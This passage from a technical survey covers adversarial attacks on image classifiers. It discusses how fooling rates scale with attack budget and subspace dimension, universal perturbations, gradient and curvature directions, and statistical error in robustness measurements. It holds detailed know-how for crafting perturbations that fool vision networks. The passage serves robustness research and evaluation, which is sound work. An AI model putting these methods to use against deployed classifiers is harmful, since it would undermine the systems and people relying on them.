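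Now choose the k values in I at random. Each value has probability k/d of being in the set, so the mean of ‖w_I‖_q^q, the sum of |wᵢ|^q over the set, is exactly (k/d)‖w‖_q^q. Taking the q-th root suggests that ‖w_I‖_q is about (k/d)^(1/q)·‖w‖_q. The budget and the subspace dimension then affect the fooling rate only through the product

ε(k/d)^(1/q).

The exponent is 1/2 for the ℓ2 norm and 1 for ℓ∞. To keep the fooling rate constant, an attacker who loses access to part of the image must increase the budget as follows:

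| Share of values the attacker may change | Increase in ℓ2 budget | Increase in ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 32 times | 1,000 times |

The norms differ because an attacker can shift an ℓ2 budget between pixel values, whereas ℓ∞ limits the change to each value separately. Suppose all weights have the same size and the attacker can change only 1% of the pixel values. Under ℓ∞, each of these values can still change by at most ε, so the effect on the score drops to 1% of what it was. Under ℓ2, the attacker can concentrate the whole budget on these values and change each by ten times as much as before, so the effect drops only to 10%.

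Pixel values run from 0 to 1, which limits how far the ℓ∞ law can extend. A common ImageNet budget is 4/255, or about 0.016. Under the law, an attacker who can change only 1% of the values needs a hundred times that budget to make up for the loss. That would be 1.57, which is impossible because no value can change by more than 1.

### When the root is safe

The error from treating the root of a mean as the mean of a root depends on how evenly the weights are spread, and it is large for the one-pixel classifier described earlier. To measure the spread, let uᵢ = |wᵢ|^q / Σⱼ|wⱼ|^q, and call N = 1/Σᵢuᵢ² the effective number of values. N equals d if all weights have the same size and 1 if only one pixel matters. The variance of the sum over the chosen values, divided by the square of its mean, is at most about d/(kN). The approximation is therefore accurate when kN/d, roughly the number of influential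 values that the attacker gets, is much larger than 1.

For weights drawn from a normal distribution and the ℓ2 norm, N is about d/3. An attacker who controls 1% of an MNIST image has fewer than three effective values, and the formula overstates the mean of ‖w_I‖₂ by about 3%. For 1% of a 224 by 224 photograph, the attacker has about 500 effective values and the error is negligible.

The law has a similar error for uniform subspaces under ℓ2 when k is very small. In the earlier example with d = 784 and a budget of 5.29, the law gives fooling rates of 15%, 38% and 68% for k = 1, 7 and 28, while the exact averages are 12%, 37% and 67%.

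Under ℓ∞, the exponent depends on the kind of subspace. In the published version of their paper, Godfrey and colleagues note that for p other than 2 their derivation requires subspaces in which the attacker changes only chosen input values. A uniform random subspace instead spreads every perturbation over the whole image. A perturbation with ℓ∞ norm ε can then have an ℓ2 norm of up to ε√d, and the score changes by at most that norm times ‖w‖₂ times the alignment, which shrinks like √(k/d). For a photograph and normally distributed weights, with k at 1% of d, upper and lower bounds show that an attacker searching a uniform random subspace needs an ℓ∞ budget between about 8 and 40 times as large. The factor of 100 applies to an attacker who controls 1% of the pixel values.

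### Tests on three networks

Godfrey and colleagues tested the law on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a nine-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked every validation image at every combination of 32 budgets and 32 subspace dimensions, both spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. For ImageNet, where each attack requires more computation, they used eight budgets, eight dimensions and a random sample of 10,000 images. Each attack took 16 steps of projected gradient descent.

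Success dropped substantially only when k/d fell below about 10%. This threshold depends on the budget. According to the law, an ℓ∞ attacker with 10% of the values does as well as an unrestricted attacker with a tenth of the budget. Success at 10% therefore stays high only if a tenth of the budget is enough for the unrestricted attacker. Under a tighter budget, success would start to drop at a larger k/d.

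The fooling-rate curves for different dimensions looked like stretched copies of each other when plotted against ε. Rescaling the horizontal axis to ε·k/d for ℓ∞ perturbations, or ε√(k/d) for ℓ2 perturbations, made them nearly coincide on all three datasets.

The evidence for this agreement is graphical, and some of the agreement was inevitable. Godfrey and colleagues counted all errors under attack, so every ImageNet curve starts at the network's ordinary error rate of about 27%, and no curve can exceed 100%. The overlap as the curves rise between these limits is more informative, and it is good evidence that the networks behave nearly linearly over the distances that matter for these attacks.

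It also counts against at least one rival prediction, which comes from a 2019 theory by Shafahi and colleagues that explains adversarial examples by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Godfrey and colleagues read the theory as predicting that success depends on ε times k raised to the power 1/2 − 1/min(2, p). For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, that power is zero, so the curves should have coincided before any rescaling, but they did not. Godfrey and colleagues do not call the theory refuted, because it rests on a chain of inequalities and other approximations might change the prediction.

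If the law holds for a given classifier, a defender can estimate the risk from a partial attack without simulating it. In the earlier example of an attacker who controls 50 of 500 inputs, the defender can run an ordinary attack on all 500 with a tenth of the ℓ∞ budget, or with 0.32 times the ℓ2 budget. The estimate may be far too low if the attacker controls the most influential inputs.

The law fails for p = 1. Here q = ∞, so the exponent 1/q is zero and the formula predicts that the subspace dimension makes no difference. But the best ℓ1 attack on a linear score puts the whole perturbation on the input value with the largest weight, and a small random set of values will probably miss it. The effect of restricting the attack to such a set depends on how the set's largest weight compares with the largest overall.

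Godfrey and colleagues estimated this ratio by assuming normally distributed weights. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions of a 224 by 224 photograph, their formula gives about 0.76, so the ℓ1 budget has to rise by about a third. For 1% of the dimensions of an MNIST image, the budget has to double. In the MNIST experiment, the ℓ1 curves were close together without rescaling when k was a sizeable share of d. The new formula worked reasonably well for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones.

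The limits on pixel values are another likely reason for the poor fit. No value can change by more than 1, so an attacker must change at least 12 values to use all of an ℓ1 budget of 12, which *Adversarial Frontiers* uses for CIFAR-10. The largest weight alone then no longer determines the result. Some of the ℓ1 curves also fell at the largest budgets, which suggests a fault in the attack (discussed later).

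### Image resolution

Larger images also increase the input dimension. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, a study from June 2026, shrank the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained separate networks for each size. The images came from three datasets: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seeds; Food-30, with 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, where the task is to tell which of ten image generators made a picture. The study used four network designs, each with no defence and with each of three defences, for a total of 192 networks across all sizes and datasets.

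For each network, the study recorded the mean squared error (MSE) at which the attack fooled the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. MSE is the average squared change per input value. The recorded MSE, which is one point on the fooling curve, fell consistently as image size increased, and the study concludes that adversarial examples become easier to construct in higher dimensions.

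Whether the perturbations became smaller depends on the unit. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is √(d·MSE), and d rises from 12,288 at 64 pixels to 480,000 at 400 pixels, a factor of 39. The norm therefore falls only if the MSE falls more than 39-fold. The results for adversarially trained networks go both ways:

| Dataset and network | MSE at 64 pixels (millionths) | MSE at 400 pixels (millionths) | ℓ2 norm at 64 pixels | ℓ2 norm at 400 pixels |
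|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, ResNet-50 | 316 | 56.8 | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| VegSeed, most robust at each size | 667 | 43.2 | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet | 34.6 | 1.49 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| ResynthDB, MobileNet | 71.1 | 0.208 | 0.93 | 0.32 |

On Food-30, the norm rose for all 12 combinations of ResNet-50, EfficientNet and MobileNet with the four training and defence options. On ResynthDB, it rose for all four versions of EfficientNet, fell for seven of the eight versions of ResNet-50 and MobileNet, and didn't change for the other. Most of these networks would therefore look more robust on large images at a fixed ℓ2 budget. The fourth design uses CLIP, an image encoder that resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so the conversion may not apply to it.

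MSE is nevertheless the fairer unit for comparing image sizes. The best attack on a classifier that averages each block of pixels in a large image, ignoring finer detail, makes the same change to every pixel in a block. The MSE required is therefore the same at any resolution, while the norm grows in proportion to the side of the image, or 6.25-fold from 64 to 400 pixels. The Food-30 norm in the table grew only 2.65-fold, so the network for large images was more fragile than this simple classifier would have been. The study's conclusion holds for the change per pixel but would be wrong as a claim about ℓ2 budgets.

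Dimension may not be the cause, since larger images also contain more detail that a network can learn to rely on. The CLIP encoder receives the same number of input values at every resolution, yet the MSE for the undefended CLIP network on Food-30 fell 6.5-fold. The study does not establish whether geometry, the data or network design is responsible.

The study also measured targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. On Food-30, a targeted attack needed 3.6 times the MSE of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. At a fixed resolution, the norm is proportional to the square root of the MSE, so the norms were 1.9 and 1.6 times as large. On ResynthDB, the ratio of the MSEs fell at first as resolution increased, but it was higher at 400 pixels than at 64.

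When the study counted all errors, including those made without an attack, the ranking of the resolutions depended on the budget. Networks for larger images could make fewer errors at very small MSE, because they were more accurate to begin with, but they made more errors at larger MSE.

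## Directions chosen with knowledge of the classifier

A well-chosen subspace can have a much higher fooling rate than the average over random subspaces. In the earlier linear example with d = 784 and a budget of 5.29, a random line fools 12% of positive inputs on average, while the line through w fools more than 99.99%, as many as an attacker who can use all 784 dimensions. The same direction works for every input because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere. A neural network's gradients differ between inputs, so the advantage of a chosen direction depends on how much those gradients have in common.

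### One vector for every photograph

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a single vector, called a universal perturbation, can fool a network on most photographs. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. For each image x whose label doesn't change when v is added, it uses DeepFool to find a short extra step that takes x + v across the boundary, and adds that step to v. If v is then over the budget, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector within the budget. It repeats this process until v fools a target share of the training images. Because it stops at the first vector that reaches the target, there may be others that fool more images.

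"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" computed each vector from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, about ten per category, and measured how often adding it changed the classifier's label on 50,000 others. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the vector's norm was limited to 2,000 in ℓ2 or 10 in ℓ∞, each about 4% of an average image's norm.

| Network | Fooling rate, ℓ2 budget 2,000 | Fooling rate, ℓ∞ budget 10 |
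|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

These rates were within 2.4 percentage points of those on the images used to build the vectors, so the vectors depend on something common to photographs in general. A vector built from only 500 images, fewer than one per category, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen photographs.

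The networks date from 2016 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current ones. The 35% rate in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* is newer, but detecting AI-generated images is too different a task for that rate to show whether networks have improved.

Random vectors with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on 10% of images, compared with 85% for the universal perturbation. Letting the attacker choose between a random vector v and −v for each image could at most double the 10%, so the universal perturbation would still fool the network more than four times as often.

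Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs a norm of about 20,000 to fool a typical ImageNet photograph. Under the semi-random noise rule, an attacker who can pick the best perturbation in a random k-dimensional subspace needs about 1/√k of that norm. With a norm of 2,000, the attacker would therefore need about 100 random dimensions and a separate perturbation for each image to fool a typical photograph, whereas the universal perturbation is one fixed vector for all images.

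### Singular vectors

To find out why one vector works on so many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the shortest perturbation they could find for each of many photographs, scaled them all to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. Each column is at a right angle to the decision boundary near its image. The matrix's singular vectors are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the columns' total squared length lies along each, and its singular values measure those amounts. For CaffeNet the singular values fell quickly, unlike those of a matrix with unrelated columns, so a few directions accounted for much of the boundary's orientation near photographs.

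They then drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of images that had not been used in the calculation. A random vector from a random 100-dimensional subspace would be ordinary noise, which had a fooling rate of 10%, so choosing the subspace well nearly quadrupled the rate. Choosing the vector as well raised it to 85%.

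Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found universal perturbations by maximising the change in a hidden layer's output, without looking for the decision boundary. A small perturbation r changes that output by about J(x)r, where the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the inputs. They looked for the single r that maximises the total size of J(x)r over a small batch of images, reasoning that a large disturbance early in the network will probably change the final label. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. Storing these matrices could take about 30 terabytes, so they used an iterative method that needs only products of the matrices with vectors.

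Their best vectors, computed from 64 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, fooled VGG-16 on 52% of 50,000 photographs, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet50 on 44%. Vectors computed from 16 images fooled VGG-19 on 56%. In their comparison, the 2016 algorithm reached about 20% with 128 images and needed roughly 3,000 to reach 60%.

These rates are lower than the 78% that the 2016 algorithm achieved on both VGG networks with 10,000 images and the same budget. The singular vector computed for VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, compared with 52% for the vector computed for VGG-16 itself. Singular vectors give a good direction with little computation, but their fooling rates can be well below that of the best single vector.

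### Leading eigenvectors of the gradients

Dohmatob and colleagues give a guarantee for subspaces built from a network's gradients. Let η(x) be the unit gradient direction at x, and let M be the average of η(x)η(x)ᵀ over positive inputs. For any unit vector u, uᵀMu is the mean squared alignment of the gradients with u. Each eigenvalue of M is therefore the mean squared alignment with its eigenvector, and the eigenvalues add up to 1 because every η(x) has length 1.

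Let V be the span of the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and let s_k be the sum of those eigenvalues. The mean squared alignment of V with the gradients is s_k, the highest possible for a fixed k-dimensional subspace. For a random subspace it is k/d. Comparing s_k with k/d shows how much better V aligns with the gradients than a random subspace does. If the gradients point equally in all directions, s_k = k/d and V is no better aligned than a random subspace. If d = 784 and the 28 largest eigenvalues sum to 0.8, the root-mean-square alignment is 0.89 for V and 0.19 for a random subspace.

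A high average could still hide many inputs with poor alignment. Theorem 1 of the paper limits their number. For any α below √s_k, the alignment falls short of α on at most a fraction

(1 − s_k)/(1 − α²)

of positive inputs, so V is viable with this fraction as δ. The proof can be short. If a is the alignment at an input, then 1 − a² is the share of the squared gradient direction outside V, and its mean is 1 − s_k. An alignment below α means that this share exceeds 1 − α². By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean μ exceeds a level c with probability at most μ/c, which gives the formula.

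With s_k = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the failure probability is at most 0.2/0.75, or about 0.27, so at least 73% of positive inputs have an alignment of 0.5 or more, whatever the input dimension. A random subspace needs about a quarter of all dimensions to reach a typical alignment of 0.5. That is 196 dimensions for an MNIST digit and 37,632 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

Theorem 5 can be combined with the earlier lower bounds. Suppose that d = 784, k = 28 and ε = 2, that margins are distributed like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, and that the gradient is constant within the budget around each input. The average fooling rate over random subspaces is then about 29%. For the chosen subspace, the theorem guarantees a rate of at least 42%, which is 68% minus 27% when the subtraction is done before rounding. The best choice of α raises this guarantee to 46%. The guarantee cannot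 exceed s_k, which is 80% in this example, at any budget, because up to a fifth of the inputs could have gradients orthogonal to V.

The main text of the paper subtracts the mean gradient direction before computing M, as is usual for a covariance, but the appendix doesn't. The theorem holds either way, since subtracting the mean can only lower the eigenvalue sum. But for a linear classifier, whose gradient is constant, subtraction makes M zero, so M no longer identifies the one direction that matters. Without subtraction, the first eigenvector is w, with eigenvalue 1.

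Dohmatob and colleagues tested the case k = 1. They computed the top eigenvector from 1,000 gradients and used it as a universal perturbation on separate test inputs, with the same kinds of small network as in their random-subspace experiments. The fooling rate rose rapidly with the budget and stayed above their predicted lower bounds. They attribute this success to the top eigenvalue, which was much larger than the others. But a large gap between eigenvalues isn't enough for a useful guarantee. A top eigenvalue of 0.1 would be about 87 times the average of the other 783, yet the theorem would allow poor alignment on at least 90% of inputs. For k above 1, the theorem also lets the attacker use a different perturbation for each input, so it doesn't establish that a universal perturbation exists.

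### Directions in which the boundary curves

A direction can be useful without aligning with the gradient. A step at a right angle to the gradient can reach a boundary that curves around the image, as in the earlier example of a point inside a sphere. Suppose an image lies inside a circular boundary of radius R, at distance r from it. The perpendicular step needed to reach the boundary has length √(2Rr − r²), which is about 4.4r when R = 10r. A step of the same length in the opposite direction also reaches the boundary, so a single vector can fool different images without needing the right sign for each.

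In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that networks have such directions in common across images. They first prove a result for flat boundaries. Suppose every image is at distance 1 from the boundary and all the perpendiculars to the boundary lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then some vector of length √(em)/δ fools at least a share 1 − δ of images, provided its sign can be chosen separately for each image. The proof averages over random vectors in that subspace, at least one of which must do as well as the average. For m = 100 and δ = 0.5, the length is 33, while noise in the full space of colour photographs needs a length of around 388. They found that m was typically too large in deep networks for this result to explain the whole effect.

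Their second theorem assumes a subspace in which the boundary curves around most images in most directions. Random vectors from this subspace are then universal perturbations, and they can be shorter when the curvature is higher.

They tested this on LeNet, trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the matrix of second derivatives that describes the boundary's curvature at the boundary points nearest to 100 training images, then averaged the matrices and kept the leading eigenvectors. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these eigenvectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen validation images. These vectors were a fifth as long as random noise must be to fool most images. The original universal algorithm had a similar fooling rate but required at least 2,000 training images.

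For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, a fifth of the noise length is about 11 times the typical distance to the boundary. By the circle formula, a perpendicular step of that length crosses the boundary if the boundary's radius of curvature is less than about 61 times the typical distance, so the boundary doesn't have to curve sharply.

Random vectors from a subspace built from perpendiculars to the boundary fooled LeNet less often. Both this result and the 85% rate support the view that curvature matters. With two labels and a flat boundary, v and −v can't both fool the same input, so random vectors from any subspace fool at most 50% of inputs on average. But LeNet chose among ten labels, so a step away from one boundary could cross another, and the 85% rate alone doesn't prove that the boundaries were curved.

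*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) found the same two-sided effect in another network trained on CIFAR-10. Adding or subtracting one striped pattern made the network label many different images "frog". But the paper also found that the strongly curved directions were largely the same as those that gradient-based attacks use. Measuring gradients may therefore find most of the useful directions in practice, even though the gradient theorem does not account for curvature.

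Jetley and colleagues also ran DeepFool inside chosen subspaces by projecting every gradient onto the subspace before each step. They built the subspaces from the singular vectors of ordinary DeepFool perturbations, starting with either the largest or the smallest singular values. The attack needed only short perturbations when the subspace contained the directions that the network used to classify images, and much longer ones when it didn't. They report average lengths instead of fooling rates at a fixed budget, so the result can't be compared directly with the random average, but it shows that a chosen subspace can also be very unfavourable to the attacker.

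### Removing the directions

Another test is to remove the part of a successful perturbation that lies in a chosen subspace and see whether the rest still fools the classifier. Johnson and Rim did this in August 2026 in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. Their classifier was a small convolutional network for MNIST with 99.48% accuracy. They attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, using perturbations of up to 10% of each image's ℓ2 norm. The attack caused errors on 28.01% of the test images.

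Their subspace has seven dimensions out of 784, and they recompute it for each image without taking a gradient with respect to the input. At each layer, they subtract the values before the ReLU from those after it, then carry the difference back to the input through the transposed weights of the earlier layers, ignoring the ReLUs on the way. This gives one direction per nonlinear layer. (They rewrite each max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each small block, as two ReLU layers, which is how a network with two convolutional and two linear layers comes to have seven.)

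| Part removed from the perturbation | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 28.01% |
| Random seven-dimensional subspace (median of five trials) | 25.42% |
| Seven-dimensional subspace computed from the network | 9.20% |

The seven computed directions matter far more than seven random ones, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to direction and how much to length. Removing a random seven-dimensional subspace shortens a perturbation by only about 0.4% on average, while removing the computed one may shorten it much more. Length has a large effect here. When Johnson and Rim cut the budget by a quarter, AutoAttack's success rate was only 11.08%. A better control would shorten the original perturbation by as much as removing the computed subspace does, without changing its direction.

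The 9.20% also doesn't measure how often an attacker who has to avoid the seven directions would succeed, because such an attacker could search the other 777 for a new perturbation instead of using what remains of the old one. The result doesn't give a fooling rate for a fixed subspace either, because the seven directions change with the image. Johnson and Rim also tried steps along the computed directions one at a time, with lengths up to three times the AutoAttack budget. These steps fooled the network on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random directions. Combinations of the seven directions might fool it on more.

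Two earlier experiments suggest that attackers can regain much of the fooling rate they lose to such a removal. Jetley and colleagues shrank photographs from 227 to 100 pixels per side and enlarged them again before classification, which removes fine detail from both the image and the perturbation. DeepFool perturbations computed for AlexNet without this resizing then fooled it on 41.65% of 2,000 images instead of all of them. Making the perturbations ten times as long raised the rate to 88.3%, and their average length was still only about 1.5% of the image's. The resizing also lowered accuracy without an attack from 57.75% to 48.1%, which fits the researchers' argument that networks classify images by the same directions that make them vulnerable.

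Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images that contained any of ten known universal perturbations. The fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, but rose to 80.0% after a second round of retraining. Their algorithm had found several nearly perpendicular universal perturbations for the same network, so training against a few of them leaves others available.

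### Knowledge from another network

An attacker who can't see the classifier's gradients may still do better than they would by searching a random subspace. The universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the five other networks in their table on more than 53% of images. They later found that the subspaces of shared curved directions for two different CIFAR-10 networks overlapped much more than random subspaces would.

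In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) use this similarity in attacks that can only query the target. They build a subspace from the gradients of a reference network on unrelated images, then draw the attacks' random search directions from it. They report substantial and consistent improvements over the same attacks without the subspace.

Their theoretical argument is less relevant to the random average. It shows that, to first order, the shortest perturbation of an image lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes, but this space depends on the image. If 1,000 images had mutually perpendicular gradients, each image would need only one direction, yet any fixed ten-dimensional subspace would capture on average at most 1% of the squared length of their normalized gradients. A fixed subspace can work well only if images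 share directions. The fast decay of the singular values shows that they do, but this doesn't follow from the class-count argument.

### What the random average can bound

For a given budget and dimension k, the fooling rate of the best k-dimensional subspace is at least the average and at most that of an attacker who can use the whole space. Within these limits, we can't use the average to predict the fooling rate of a particular subspace chosen with knowledge of the classifier.

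The average fooling rate over random subspaces limits how common effective subspaces can be. If the average is 12%, then by Markov's inequality at most 24% of random subspaces can fool the classifier on half or more of the inputs. This makes the average a useful baseline. A subspace presented as effective should have a higher fooling rate than the average at the same budget and dimension. An attacker with no information about the classifier can expect no more than the average from a single random subspace.

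A low average fooling rate is not evidence that a classifier is safe from an attacker who has information about it. In the linear example at the start, only about one random line in 3,000 fools the classifier on half or more of the positive inputs, so an attacker drawing lines at random would need thousands of attempts to find one. An attacker who can compute a single gradient finds the line that fools the classifier on practically all of these inputs.

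## Sampling error from images, subspaces and training runs

Comparing a chosen subspace with the random average, or a defended network with an undefended one, means comparing rates measured on finite samples. The result depends on how far chance alone could move those rates. Suppose for now that the attack finds a fooling perturbation whenever one exists. (Errors from weaker attacks are the subject of the next section.)

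### Intervals for a single rate

If the true rate is p and the n test images are an independent random sample, the measured rate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95% of samples give a fooling rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate p. This margin is largest when p is 50%, where it is ±3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images and ±1 point for 10,000.

Here n is the number of images in the rate's denominator. FR(V; ε) counts only inputs that start in the positive region, so if 500 of 1,000 images start there, n is 500 and the margin is ±4.4 points. An average over classes can be less precise than the pooled rate. If an attack fools half of 900 tank pictures and half of 100 truck pictures, the pooled rate has a standard error of 1.6 points and the class average has a standard error of 2.6 points, because the class average gives both classes equal weight despite the small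 number of truck pictures.

The simple interval works badly near 0% and 100%. If an attack fools 2 of 100 images, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, and if it fools none, the interval has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It consists of all values of p that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors of the measured rate p̂. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

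For 2 fooled images out of 100, this gives 0.6% to 7.0%. For none out of 1,000, it gives 0% to 0.38%.

A whole fooling curve needs a wider margin of error than a single point on it, because a large error could occur at any of its points. The curve is a cumulative distribution of distances, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds its error. With n images, the probability that the measured curve differs from the true one by more than t at some budget is at most 2exp(−2nt²). The entire measured curve is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence for 1,000 images, and within 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 images.

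### Two classifiers on the same images

Suppose an attack fools classifier A on 520 of 1,000 images and classifier B on 490 of 1,000. If the classifiers were tested on separate samples of images, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of 2.2 points and could easily be due to chance. Testing both on the same images can give a much more precise comparison, because the effects of images that are easy or hard for both classifiers cancel out.

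Let b be the number of images on which the attack fools only A, and c the number on which it fools only B. The difference between the rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If b = 40 and c = 10, the standard error is 0.7 points and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 4.4 points. If b = 215 and c = 185, the totals are still 520 and 490, but the standard error is 2.0 points and the interval includes zero. The two published rates are the same in both cases, so readers need b and c, or the outcome for each image, to tell them apart.

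When the attack uses random subspaces, both classifiers should also be attacked in the same subspace on each image. Otherwise one may look more robust only because its subspaces happened to be less favourable to the attacker.

### New subspaces or shared ones

To estimate the average fooling rate, a researcher has to sample subspaces as well as images. Godfrey and colleagues used a new subspace for each image to keep the variance of their estimate low. A researcher could instead draw m subspaces and test every image in each.

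To compare the two designs, let Z(x, V) be 1 if the attacker can fool input x within V and 0 otherwise. Its mean over inputs and subspaces is the average fooling rate p. We can split Z into four parts:

Z(x, V) = p + S(V) + T(x) + R(x, V).

S(V) is the fooling rate of V minus p, and T(x) is the share of subspaces that fool x minus p. R(x, V) is the remainder, which includes effects such as a subspace working unusually well on one image. Their variances are σ_V², σ_X² and σ_XV², respectively. By construction, R averages to zero over inputs for any fixed subspace, and over subspaces for any fixed input. The three parts are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances sum to the variance of Z, which is p(1 − p) because Z is either 0 or 1.

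With a new subspace for each image, the n outcomes are independent, so the variance of their mean is

p(1 − p)/n = (σ_V² + σ_X² + σ_XV²)/n.

With shared subspaces, the mean of the nm outcomes contains the average of only m values of S and n values of T, together with nm uncorrelated values of R. Its variance is

σ_V²/m + σ_X²/n + σ_XV²/(nm).

More images shrink the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged, so they cannot make up for too few subspaces.

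The earlier linear example, with d = 784, k = 28, a budget of 5.29 and an average fooling rate of 67.4%, gives σ_V² ≈ 0.004, σ_X² ≈ 0.184 and σ_XV² ≈ 0.032. The standard errors are then:

| Positive images | Subspaces | Attacks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | a new one for each image | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 shared | 1,000 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 shared | 10,000 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 10 shared | 100,000 | 2.1 |
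| 1,000 | 100 shared | 100,000 | 1.5 |

An average over 100,000 attacks that share ten subspaces is less precise than an average over 1,000 attacks that each use a new subspace. Treating the 10,000 outcomes in the third row as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points, a fifth of the correct value.

The error from sharing subspaces depends on σ_V. In the colour-photograph version of the example, fooling rates vary between subspaces by only about 1.7 points, so ten shared subspaces add an error of about 0.5 points. For the one-pixel classifier, only 1% of pixel subspaces contain perturbations that fool it, so ten shared subspaces have a 90% chance of missing the relevant pixel. The measured rate would then be zero for any number of images. If one of the ten did include the pixel, the measured rate would be about 10%, ten times the true average.

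New subspaces are therefore better for estimating the average, but one image per subspace is not enough to measure how much subspaces differ. Two different images per subspace are enough to estimate σ_V², because their outcomes have only the subspace in common and so their covariance equals σ_V². In the linear example, 500 subspaces with two images each give the average almost as precisely as 1,000 subspaces with one.

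For the one-pixel classifier, 500 such pairs would include about five in which the attacker fools both images, compared with 0.05 if the outcomes were independent. Smaller differences between subspaces need more data. For the linear example, 500 pairs are too few to detect the σ_V² of 0.004, because their covariance has a standard error of about 0.01. With 50 subspaces and 200 separate images for each, one can compare the 50 rates directly. Their variance overstates σ_V² because it includes the sampling variance from using 200 images per rate, which one has to subtract.

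None of this applies if the problem fixes the subspace, for example because an attacker controls one particular sensor. Then only one V matters, and the binomial interval is the right one.

### Training runs

A network's fooling rate also depends on the random weights that training starts from. Dohmatob and colleagues plot error bars from five training runs, which account for this randomness. Such error bars may not include the error from using a finite set of images. If all five networks are tested on the same images, a sample that happens to be unusually easy to attack raises all five rates together and barely changes the spread between them.

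Five runs also give only a rough idea of the spread. Suppose the five rates are 60%, 64%, 66%, 69% and 71%. Their mean is 66% and their standard deviation is 4.3 points, so the mean has a standard error of 1.9 points. If the variation between runs is roughly normal, a 95% interval from so few values must extend 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, which gives 61% to 71%. An error bar of one standard error on each side would contain the true mean only about 63% of the time.

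Someone estimating how vulnerable one finished network is can ignore variation between training runs, because that network's weights will not change. But the variation matters for a claim that a training method lowers the fooling rate, because such a claim covers all the networks the method might produce. Even ten thousand test images cannot support such a claim if only one network was trained with each method.

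### Why random noise misses the weakness

It would be much cheaper to test a classifier by adding random noise to each image and looking for label changes, without any search for the best perturbation. In high dimensions, this misses nearly all of the vulnerability. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a simple bound for an image at distance r from a flat boundary. If the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius s ≥ r around the image, the probability that it changes the label is at most

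½(1 − r²/s²)^(d/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, noise from a ball with twice the radius necessary to reach the decision boundary has a probability below 10⁻¹⁹¹ of crossing it. Even at ten times the necessary radius, the probability is at most one in ten million. Noise of length s typically moves the image only about s/√d towards or away from the boundary, so it is unlikely to cross unless the boundary is about that close. Sutton and colleagues also construct a case in which typical distances to the boundary shrink towards zero as the dimension grows. Noise still reveals the weakness in that case, but such a classifier would also be too unstable to use.

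They tested this on networks that each distinguished two classes, using images from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and a German traffic sign dataset. They ran a gradient-based attack on each image. When it succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack's length, and counted the image if any of them changed the label. The table gives the medians over pairs of classes for test images.

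| Dataset | Images the attack fooled | Of these, fooled by noise at 2 times the length | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |

On ImageNet, the attack fooled two ready-made networks on 94% and 97% of images. Noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation succeeded on only 2.5% and 1.4% of those images, again with 2,000 attempts per image. Testing with noise alone would have made these networks look very stable.

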